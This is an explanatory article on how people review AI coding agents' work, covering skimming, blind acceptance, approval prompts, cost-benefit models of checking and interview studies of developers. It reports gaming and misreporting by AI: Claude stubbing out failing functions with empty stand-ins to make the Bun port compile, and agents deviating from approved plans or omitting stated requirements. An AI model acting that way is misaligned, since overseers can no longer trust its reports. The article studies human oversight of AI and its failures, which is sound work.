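# Human review of AI agent outputs: skimming, blind acceptance and interactive previews

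## What an AI agent hands over for review

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a file editor or web browser, to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. When the work matters, a person usually reads what the agent plans to do, allows or refuses particular actions, and examines the result. This practice is easiest to follow in software, because programmers had reviewed one another's code for decades before agents arrived, and agents now submit their work through much the same procedure.

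*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer asks a language model for a feature, skims the resulting code and approves it. The code contains a division by zero, which makes the program fail during enrollment and prevents a student from enrolling. Camargo doesn't specify the feature, so suppose it is a label on each course page that shows the percentage of seats taken. The program divides the number of enrolled students by the number of seats, which is zero until someone enters it. The developer had several chances to catch the mistake before it affected the student.

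### From request to merge

The task begins with a one- or two-sentence request to show on every course page how full the course is. The agent has built nothing yet, and the developer can still change anything.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three widely used coding agents, each have a plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan and waits for approval before changing anything. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how the agent prepares this plan. The agent reads the files around the place where the new component belongs, looks up what they depend on, runs commands to trace how data moves through the program, and then lists the files it will modify and how it will change them. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent work on its own, approve it but decide on each edit separately, send it back with comments, or open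 it in a text editor and rewrite it. Some newer tools turn the plan into an interactive preview, which the reviewer can explore, comment on or edit in place. A correction takes almost no effort at this stage. One added line, "no percentage for courses without seats", would have saved the student's enrollment. But the developer has to notice that the line is missing, and everything already in the plan may be right. The agent also may not follow the plan after it is approved. *WAYPOINT* cites an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently deviated from their plans.

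Once the work starts, the agent may stop at an approval prompt, which asks the developer to allow or refuse a particular action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a prompt comes before most file edits, shell commands and uses of the network, so the developer reviews one action at a time. In the enrollment task, one of these prompts would include the faulty division among other lines. Many developers now see few such prompts, because current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the developer's place. That model blocks actions that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to follow hostile instructions, and a division by zero doesn't fall into any of these categories.

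As it works, an agent produces a trace, the record it shows of its steps, reasons and intermediate results. On GitHub, a site where programmers keep and review shared code, the trace is a session log. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the logs for Copilot, GitHub's own agent, contain its reasoning and the tools it used. The developer can redirect or stop Copilot mid-task, and every saved set of changes links back to the log.

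The finished work appears as a diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from existing files. The developer can examine the code as a whole. They can also correct it by hand, ask the agent to try again, or discard it all.

In a team, the change then goes into a pull request, which its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the shared codebase. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request page shows the diff, the discussion, the history of the change, the results of automated tests and whether anything is blocking the merge. Colleagues can comment on single lines and ask for changes. If the project requires approvals, they must come from someone other than the developer who asked Copilot for the work, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Administrators can now let an AI reviewer's approval count toward the required number, according to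 GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), but this option is off by default.

Merging makes the change part of the codebase. If the change has a fault, the developer can still undo it with another change, but by then users may have run into the fault.

At each of these points, the developer may skim the output, reading only part of it or reading too fast to judge it before deciding. Blind acceptance means approving the output without examining it at all. Both terms describe what the reviewer does, whether or not the output is correct. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output that adequate checking would have led the developer to reject. Camargo's developer did this after skimming the diff. A developer who blindly accepts a correct change is lucky but has not over-relied, and neither has one who checks properly and misses a bug that no adequate check would have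 found.

### What review is for

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the programmers' top reason for reviewing code, ranked first by about 44% of them. But only 14% of the comments concerned a defect, usually a small logic error, while 29% were suggestions for cleaner or more readable code. Several interviewees complained that some colleagues comment on formatting because it is easy and miss the real mistakes.

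Bacchelli and Bird trace this gap to the need to understand the change, which they found to be the main work of code review. Interviewees described it as their biggest difficulty. Questions and answers about a change and the reasons for it made up the second-largest group of comments, and programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. Nine in ten said that unfamiliar files take them longer. To understand a change, reviewers read the description, ran the code, sent emails, and often talked to the author in person. In the enrollment bug, a reviewer must know that a course can exist with no seats to see that the division is dangerous, and this fact about the university may not appear anywhere in the diff.

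When an agent writes the code, the reviewer also has to check whether the agent understood the request. Code that displays the percentage of seats still free may run without errors and pass every automated test, even though the developer asked for something else.

Review is also meant to keep people's knowledge of the system current. All but one of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees brought up learning without being asked, and one manager valued reviews for training "backup developers" for parts of the code that only one or two experts knew. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that teams got this benefit by accident. Senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, so review kept pace, and the team learned how the system fit together by reading each other's diffs. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Better tests could in principle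 replace the defect-finding part of review, but they do not teach anyone how the system works.

Review also establishes who is responsible for a change. Some open-source projects state explicitly who that is. *To Ban or not to Ban?*, a 2026 study of how such projects govern AI contributions, quotes one that calls the human contributor "the sole party responsible" and rejects "The AI generated it" as an answer. Developers surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected people to keep reviewing AI-generated code, some for legal reasons. Camargo extends the question of responsibility to the release process, the software that coordinates the model and its tools, and the organization that runs the service. Establishing responsibility is the only purpose of review that blind acceptance still serves, at least formally, because an approval can settle who is responsible even if the approver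 read nothing.

### A million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a change that, unlike the enrollment feature, was too large to read. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. In May 2026, with Sumner as the one engineer in charge, about 64 instances of the AI model Claude ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.) The resulting diff added 1,009,272 lines, and after later cleanup the Rust code was about 780,000 lines.

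Two sources suggest how fast a person can review code effectively. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had followed a fixed personal review routine. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an AgileConnection report on 2,500 reviews at Cisco, puts the upper limit higher, at 400 to 500 lines an hour, and suggests that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. That report drew on analysis by the vendor of the review tool.

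| Reading pace | Hours for the merged diff (1,009,272 lines) | Hours for the later code (about 780,000 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour (Kemerer and Paulk) | 5,046 | 3,900 |
| 500 lines an hour, the upper limit at Cisco (AgileConnection) | 2,019 | 1,560 |
| 1,000 lines an hour, probably not reading (AgileConnection) | 1,009 | 780 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, reading the merged diff full-time would take two and a half years at the careful pace and one year at the fast one. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the Cisco report advises reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Formal inspection, in which reviewers prepare separately beforehand, takes far longer. The University of Washington lecture slide *Inspection rate* estimates about 40 person-years for a million lines. A faithful translation may be faster to review for someone who knows the original, though comparing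 the two means reading the original as well. None of this changes the order of magnitude. Sumner would have had to read about 3,800 lines an hour, without sleep, to finish the whole diff within the 11 days.

In the older Cisco data, fifty developers put 3.2 million lines through review in ten months. That is 6,400 lines per developer per month, which takes 16 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. The Bun port produced 1,300 lines a minute at its peak, and a careful reader going at 200 lines an hour would need six and a half hours to read one minute of that output.

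People disagree about whether anyone should try to read every line of such a change. Sumner read much of the new code side by side with the old and relied on other checks for the rest. The most important was Bun's existing test suite, which contains over a million assertions and worked unchanged on the new version because it is written in TypeScript. Before merging, Sumner waited for the whole suite to pass on all platforms and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. At least two other instances of Claude also reviewed every piece of code. They saw the diff without the author's reasoning, and their only job was to find reasons it was wrong. They caught, among other things, code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner spent much of the time watching this process and correcting its instructions. At one point Claude misunderstood the instruction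 to get all the code to compile and replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), all of which Bun's team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an assertion contained a call that did necessary work. Zig runs such a call in every build, but Rust drops the whole expression from the version that users get. A person comparing the two files would have seen nearly identical lines and might well have missed the bug even with 5,000 hours of reading.

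Sumner had an advantage over the enrollment developer because he was porting an existing program. The new program should do what the old one did, and years of tests had already recorded much of that behavior. The enrollment developer is adding a new feature, so a test for a course without seats exists only if somebody thinks of that case.

### When an approval carries information

Sumner pressed the merge button, and Camargo's developer in effect did the same. Such an approval is evidence of the work's quality only to the extent that the person would have been less likely to approve bad work.

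Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious flaw. If a reviewer approves all 100, 10% of the approved changes are flawed, the same share as before the review, so the team learns nothing from the approvals. If the reviewer approves every sound change but rejects half of the flawed ones, 5 of the 95 approved changes are flawed, or about 5%. If the reviewer rejects nine of the ten flawed changes, the share falls to 1 in 91. How much an approval lowers the chance of a flaw depends on the ratio between the chance of approving sound work and the chance of approving flawed work. That ratio is 1, 2 and 10 in these three cases.

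Researchers cannot work out this ratio from the share of work that people approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic thinks the first figure indicates that many people click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. If 3% of the commands were dangerous and users refused exactly those, the approval rate would also be 97%. The higher rejection rate for plans shows that people do object to them, though some users may only have changed their minds about what to build. To find out whether reviewers can tell good work from bad, a researcher has to know which pieces were bad.

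A review may leave a person feeling in control of the agent and understanding the work better, without leading them to reject any more flawed changes than before. Both effects are easier to measure than the ability to catch flawed changes, and easy to mistake for it.

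## Why careful people start to skim

Reading an agent's output carefully takes time immediately, while skimming does harm only if an error gets through, and that harm may fall on somebody else. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is largely a response to such trade-offs. They draw on the idea from behavioral economics that people weigh the effort a strategy takes against its benefits, usually without being aware of it. If so, over-reliance should become rarer when checking gets easier or mistakes have more serious consequences.

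In earlier experiments, people accepted wrong AI answers at least as often with an explanation as without one. Other researchers mostly blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations took too much work to check. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have no new reason to check.

### The maze experiments

To test this, they used mazes because they could adjust the difficulty. They asked people recruited online which of a maze's four possible exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so participants could check the suggestion by following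 the route instead of solving the maze.

The five studies involved 731 people. Highlighting the route made no difference to over-reliance in small mazes, which fits the theory, because small mazes take little effort to solve anyway. It also made no difference in medium-sized mazes, where the researchers had expected an effect. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. When the researchers turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.

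In the largest mazes, 114 participants also over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them $0.50 than when it earned them $0.01. In the last study, people could give up part of their reward to see the AI's route, and they gave up more when the maze was harder or the route was easier to read.

Solving a maze is very different from reviewing a diff. Anyone who followed the highlighted route could see every error in it, whereas an agent's account of its own work may leave out its errors. Participants also practiced with feedback first, so they had already seen the AI make mistakes. The studies do establish that effort and reward affect over-reliance, at least in a low-stakes puzzle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to code review and objects that telling reviewers to try harder "treats attention as a personality trait". Reconstructing what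 a change should do and running the relevant tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve", so even someone who intends to be careful may end up reviewing superficially.

### When reading pays

A simple model makes the trade-off concrete. Careful reading pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the output contains a serious error, d is the chance that reading finds the error, L is the loss if it gets through, and c is the cost of reading. The figures that follow are illustrative, and no study measured them. Suppose that reading takes 20 minutes, that it finds 60% of serious errors, and that an error costs 300 minutes of work if it gets through. Reading then saves 180 minutes times p, so it pays only if p is above 20/180, or about 11%.

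The reviewer doesn't know p and has to estimate it from experience. One standard method, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of an error in the next output at 1/(n + 2) after n outputs without one. The estimate starts at one half, for a reviewer who knows nothing about the agent, and falls with every output that looks correct.

| Output | Estimated chance of an error | Expected saving from reading | Cost of reading |
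|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 90 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 4th | 20% | 36 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 8th | 11.1% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 15th | 6.3% | 11 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 30th | 3.2% | 6 minutes | 20 minutes |

Reading the eighth output takes as much effort as it seems likely to save, and from the ninth on it takes more. This happens without the reviewer becoming lazier. The stakes and the effort of reading are the same as on the first day, but the reviewer now expects reading to save less.

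But seven clean outputs are weak evidence. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 20% of its outputs. A careful reader finds 60% of these, so each output has an 88% chance of looking clean. About 41% of careful readers would therefore see seven clean outputs in a row and stop reading this agent's work, although each reading would have saved 36 minutes on average. Part of their mistake is treating "I found no error" as "there was no error". A reviewer who allowed for the errors that reading misses would continue until the fourteenth output. The model also leaves out what the reviewer learns about the agent by reading, which is most useful at the beginning.

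*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a similar model in which an error takes ten hours to fix and checking is no longer worthwhile once the AI errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts. To show with 95% confidence that an AI is that good, a reviewer has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. By the same method, the 11% threshold above requires 26 clean outputs if the reviewer catches every error, and 44 if the reviewer catches 60% of them. Someone who only wants to minimize expected loss can stop before reaching 95% confidence, but a reviewer who stops after seven is close to guessing whether the AI is good enough.

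### How skimming hides its own cost

Once reviewers start to skim, they get worse evidence of how often the agent errs. Suppose a skimmer notices one error in ten. If 20% of the agent's outputs contain an error, the skimmer sees errors in only 2%. If the reviewer takes 2% as the true rate, 20 minutes of careful reading appears to save 3.6 minutes. It would really save 36 minutes, or 30 if we count only the errors that skimming would have missed.

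Over 50 outputs, this reviewer approves nine serious errors and notices one, which may not be enough to make the reviewer read carefully again. After a single error in n outputs, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an error in the next output at 2/(n + 2), which is above 11% only if n is 15 or less. An error noticed early sends the reviewer back to careful reading, but after 50 outputs the estimate is only about 4%.

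Two experiments suggest that real people get stuck in much the same way. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed an error in an AI's step-by-step reasoning agreed with it and trusted it nearly as much as when the reasoning was flawless. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones, but ended up trusting the assistant that made the false claims just as much. The researchers suggest that people who doubt an answer may need outside confirmation before they begin to doubt its source. In software, that confirmation often comes only when something breaks. A blatant error can still make someone more careful. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, began to check more after an AI cited a nonexistent article.

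Lijo also calculates how much time this kind of over-trust wastes. In the same example, a reviewer who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses about 33 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Timing only the reviewer's work would show the saving but miss the loss. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

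### When someone else bears the loss

So far L has been the whole loss, but a reviewer may count only their own share. If 60 of the 300 minutes fall on the reviewer and the rest on colleagues and users, reading is worth the reviewer's time only when p is above 56%. Laplace's rule starts p at 50%, so this reviewer has no selfish reason to read even the first output. A reviewer who bears half the loss reads the first three outputs and stops at the fourth.

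*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyzes this conflict between workers and employers in more general terms. In its model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how thoroughly to check the result, while the employer has its own gains and losses from the outcome. Even perfectly rational workers who know exactly how reliable the AI is can check less than their employer would want. A worker's best choice is generally to delegate the whole task or none of it, so a tiny difference in verification skill can determine whether someone does the task by hand or delegates it and checks the result. AI can improve the work of people who are good at checking, while the work of others gets worse because they delegate too much and check too little.

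An employer could encourage reading by paying a bonus for every correct output. But reading raises the chance of a correct output only by p × d, so the bonus must be worth more than c/(p × d). With the figures above, that is 167 minutes of pay if the agent errs in 20% of outputs, and 1,667 minutes if it errs in 2%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI improves. The problem comes from work by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. In Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people likewise have less reason to stay attentive as AI gets better, so a stronger algorithm can worsen the combined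 results of the person and the AI.

Adding a second reviewer may not help, because each can leave the checking to the other. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, an essay on review design, cites a 2018 experiment by Cymek in which pairs who got no individual feedback detected fewer failures of an automated system than people who monitored it alone.

### What a better display can change

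Suppose a better display cuts the time needed to read an output from 20 minutes to 8. Reading is then worthwhile whenever p is above 4.4%, and a reviewer who follows Laplace's rule reads 21 outputs before stopping, instead of seven or eight. But for a skimmer who believes the error rate is 2%, reading is worthwhile only if it takes less than 3.6 minutes. A better display therefore helps reviewers more if they have not yet started to skim.

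The new display can also lower d, the share of serious errors that reviewers find. If a neat summary cuts that share from 60% to 24%, the threshold returns to 11%, and reviewers who do read catch fewer errors than before. They may well enjoy it more and feel that they understand the work.

Lijo's model, in which people choose how long to check, implies that fewer errors get through if checking becomes easier. A more accurate AI does not have the same effect, because a well-informed worker responds by spending less time checking. The work gets faster, but the share of outputs that go out with an error stays the same until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked.

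The analysis above treats d as fixed, but it probably isn't. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so verifying very accurate output can take more effort per error found, even for a reviewer who reads all of it.

### When the reviewer means to check

The cost-benefit account explains why a person decides not to read. Psychologists have also studied people who intend to check and still miss things.

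*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines operators who supervise automated industrial plants. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator cannot retrace the computer's decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

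Monitoring also gets harder over the years. People retain knowledge of a process by using it and seeing what happens, so an operator who only watches gradually loses the ability to recognize a fault. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. A programmer who no longer writes code may likewise find fewer faults, even when reading as patiently as before. Lack of context adds to the effort. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, while a reviewer often opens an agent's pull request without any such preparation. Requiring people to keep a record doesn't guarantee attention either, since they can write down readings without taking them in.

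*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two related problems. **Automation complacency** means monitoring a system less closely than one should, and it appears when other tasks compete for attention. **Automation bias** means using the system's recommendation as a substitute for looking at the evidence. People then overlook problems the system does not flag and follow its incorrect advice. Both problems occur in experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them. On a pure cost-benefit account, we would not expect automation bias when the contrary evidence is on the same screen and takes seconds to read. The blue routes in the maze study are evidence against a strong version of that account, though the study had only 15 participants.

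The **vigilance decrement** is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals as they keep watching for them. Norman Mackworth first studied it systematically in radar operators during the Second World War, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. Bainbridge put the limit for effective watching at about half an hour. More recent research finds a measurable loss within 15 minutes, and sometimes within five, according to *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*.

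The vigilance decrement is among the most robust effects in cognitive psychology, but Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research* that its cause remains unsettled after more than 75 years. One theory, described by Hemmerich and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, is that demanding tasks exhaust a limited mental resource. Another is that people get bored, in which case rewards should help. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that they can. Answering approval prompts all afternoon resembles watching a radar screen more than reading a diff does, because a diff gives the reader something to do.

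**Habituation** is the weakening of a person's response to something repeated. Approval prompts seem likely to cause it because they look alike and usually turn out to be harmless. If habituation is why reviewers skim, a prompt that looks different should get more attention even when the action behind it is no riskier. A reviewer who was only weighing the risk against the effort of checking would treat the new and familiar prompts the same.

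**Anchoring** is the pull of an initial value or answer on later judgments. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* gives the example of a reviewer who sees an AI's recommendation to approve an application before looking at the documents. The reviewer then tends to look for reasons to approve it instead of asking what the documents support. This can happen even to someone who reads every page. A developer with the enrollment plan from the previous section might check each step carefully and never think of courses without seats, because they are only considering what the plan covers.

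Rising approval rates, such as those on GitHub, are consistent with nearly all of these explanations. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to change one condition at a time and count the errors reviewers find.

| Account | What should help if nothing else changes |
|---|---|
| Cost-benefit choice | Higher stakes for the reviewer, or output that takes less effort to check |
| Automation complacency | Fewer competing tasks |
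| Automation bias | Evidence without a verdict from the AI |
| Vigilance decrement | A break, or a shorter session |
| Habituation | A prompt that looks different |
| Anchoring | The evidence first and the AI's proposal afterwards |
| Loss of skill | Regular practice at doing the work by hand |

The accounts can all be true at once, and they overlap. Tiredness and competing tasks both make reading harder, so a defender of the cost-benefit account could claim complacency and the vigilance decrement as further support. This is also a weakness, because a theory that can count any obstacle to reading as support is hard to refute. The account has the most trouble explaining people who took the time to read, had every reason to be careful, and still accepted the wrong answer.

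### When skimming is reasonable

Some outputs are not worth 20 minutes of careful reading. If an error would take 30 minutes to fix, careful reading loses time even when an error is certain. If it would take 3,000 minutes, careful reading saves time as long as the error rate is above 1.1%, so a reviewer who follows Laplace's rule should read the first 88 outputs. Even the skimmer who thinks the error rate is 2% should read these outputs carefully.

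The interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. The stakes are a good reason to vary how much they read. Being in a hurry leaves less time for reading but doesn't make an error less harmful.

Other checks can also make skimming reasonable. If an agent makes errors in 20% of its outputs and automated tests catch three quarters of them, 5% of outputs still contain an error when they reach the reviewer. At that rate, reading every output is worthwhile if each takes 8 minutes, but not if each takes 20. Checking everything can also do harm. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

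Reviewers have to estimate p from evidence other than skimming, such as outputs that somebody examined properly or faults that users reported. When the evidence is thin, overestimating p is safer than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes about 7 minutes per task, while underestimating it tenfold loses 33. The loss also has to include the harm to everyone affected by an error. In the enrollment example, the developer may have seen a percentage label on a course page as a 30-minute problem at worst, but the student who could not enroll would have put the loss much higher.

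## What developers say about their own reviewing

When researchers ask developers why they skim, many of their answers concern effort and risk, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Before designing Waypoint, an interactive preview for agents' plans, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners recruited through their own professional networks. Nine worked at large software companies and one was a student, and their experience ranged from an internship to more than ten years. In video calls of 30 to 45 minutes, the researchers asked when and why they requested plans, how they inspected them, when they revised or rejected them, and what made this difficult.

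### Accepting a plan and checking later

Six of the ten developers said they skimmed plans, limited the time they gave them, or simply passed through the review step. Five said they had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Four reported both, so seven of the ten reported at least one. One spent less than five minutes on a plan, and another read at most a page before accepting.

People who accepted plans without fully understanding them often said that they could undo the implementation later, or that they expected to inspect the result instead. Both reasons reduce the loss L in the earlier model. The developer who spent less than five minutes on a plan read the resulting code line by line, which is sensible if the plan's mistakes show up in the code. This works less well when the plan describes the wrong feature, because the developer then reads a whole diff and discards it.

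Another interviewee did the reverse and barely reviewed finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Either habit can work for someone who follows a change from plan to merge. But in a team, the person who approves the plan may count on a colleague to read the code, while that colleague skims it, assuming somebody studied the plan.

One participant said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. This doesn't prove that skipping was a bad policy. If such a section takes three minutes to read, reading them all saves time only when more than one in ten contains a problem of that size. People also tend to remember the skipped section that caused trouble and forget the others.

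One interviewee said that after an agent had repeatedly asked for confirmation, they stopped discussing the plan and just pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". This sounds more like habituation than a decision that reviewing wasn't worth the effort, although someone who has seen a hundred harmless prompts also has reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

Closer reading would not have caught every error. Participants often checked whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that relied on a dependency the team could not use because of a network constraint documented only deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Developers who learn that plans leave out such facts have less reason to read the plans closely, because reading catches fewer of the serious errors.

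The interviewers were looking for problems that a new tool could solve, so their questions prompted people to talk about difficulties. Even if the ten interviewees had been a random sample, a result of six out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 26% to 88% of all practitioners.

### Plans and tests as stand-ins for the code

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They recruited through professional contacts and referrals, and accepted only people who used agents for work at least weekly. Twelve participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms hesitant to take part. The researchers asked what participants did before, during and after an agent's run, how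 they tested whether its work was correct, and which artifacts they inspected.

The answers covered four kinds of oversight:

- **A priori control** means setting limits before the agent starts, for instance with a list of things it must never delete.
- **Co-planning** means working out the plan together with the agent, often by splitting the task into small pieces or writing the crucial bit of code by hand.
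- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the run and stepping in.
- **Post hoc review** means examining and correcting the result.

Participants talked most about reviewing an agent's work after it finished and rarely watched agents as they worked. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who did mostly glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

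Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped live monitoring because they delegated small tasks. One participant said a typical run on production software lasted a "few dozen seconds to a minute". A developer who ignores a one-minute run can read all of its output right afterwards. Nobody could do that with a run like the 11-day Bun port, and Sumner spent much of that time watching. The finding that people skip live monitoring may therefore not apply to the longer tasks developers now give agents.

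Participants used several substitutes for reading the code when they reviewed finished work. Five treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," said one, who didn't care what the agent did in between. Another had switched to writing detailed specifications because critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

Reading just the plan works only if the agent follows it, and the analysis of 16,991 agent runs mentioned earlier found that agents often don't. Some developers Felder and colleagues interviewed had learned this from experience. One had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the implementation.

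Other participants relied on test results, which they found much quicker to review than code. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the source code as "a complete black box". Sumner's port came close to this, with a test suite that predated the agent's work. Tests that the agent writes itself are weaker evidence, because if it misunderstood the request, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

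Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these habits as "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations", and many of the developers interviewed do experience them as necessary. But one participant read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on this person knowing exactly how the code worked. So some developers still manage without the shortcuts, at least on small tasks.

### Developers who read every change

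*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reported more reassuring results at about the same time. ("Vibe coding" means trusting an agent's code without carefully reviewing it.) Nine of the 13 developers in the study carefully reviewed every change the agent made. The researchers watched each developer work with agents for 45 minutes on tasks the developer had chosen, then interviewed them for half an hour. All 13 had at least three years of professional experience, and the researchers recruited nearly all of them through their own networks.

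Of the remaining four, one wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations. The other three didn't always read the agent's code, but they watched its decisions and the program's behavior. Two of them rejected software packages that the agent tried to install.

All three developers who skipped code were working outside their usual field, while the nine careful reviewers were working within theirs. This fits the cost-benefit account, since unfamiliar code takes longer to read and the reader finds fewer errors in it. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants likewise said that with an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model." But all three developers were also working on something they could check in a running interface, so the type of task may matter as much as familiarity.

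Huang and colleagues also emailed a survey to 4,141 GitHub users who had been active around AI-related projects. They received 249 responses and analyzed the 99 from people who had enough experience and whose answers didn't look AI-generated. They asked respondents about their latest task with an agent, their priorities, and their prompting. They also asked how often respondents felt they had to change the agent's code, and the average answer was about half the time. None thought agents could replace human decision-making. The researchers sought out people who were positive about AI, so it is hard to say how typical the respondents are.

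These results conflict less with the accounts of skimming than the title suggests. Huang and colleagues mostly describe how people review code, while Felder and colleagues asked about plans, and the interviewee who rushed through the plan but read all the code would fit both papers. The changes in the observed sessions were also small. Developers gave the agent a median of 1.8 steps per prompt, and two with plans of about 70 steps never ran more than six at once. The developers also knew that researchers were watching and recording them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

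Developers also read more closely when the stakes are higher. Several interviewees in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of AI assistants and security awareness, said they reviewed production code more rigorously than internal or experimental code. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype whose design didn't matter.

A developer who reads every line of an agent's code may still be unable to judge it. Another participant in that study had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, but also said, "I'm not a judge of Go." An observer who recorded only whether developers read each change would have counted this as careful review. Huang and colleagues documented how developers control an agent through planning,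 prompting, testing and reading, but did not measure how many errors the developers caught.

### Review across organizations

Larger surveys cover more people in less depth. LeadDev, a publisher and conference organizer for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom completed the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports these answers, among others:

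| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it | 82% |
| They understand the intent of the code but not every detail | 58% |
| Their organization relies on AI agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in software delivery | 45% |
| They feel very sure that they understand changes by AI as well as changes by people | 26% |
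| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's architectural impact | 18% |

If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 40% said both that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code and that they themselves don't understand every detail. Evidently, developers can manually review code without fully understanding it. The 26% figure excludes anyone who was only fairly confident, so it is less alarming than it looks.

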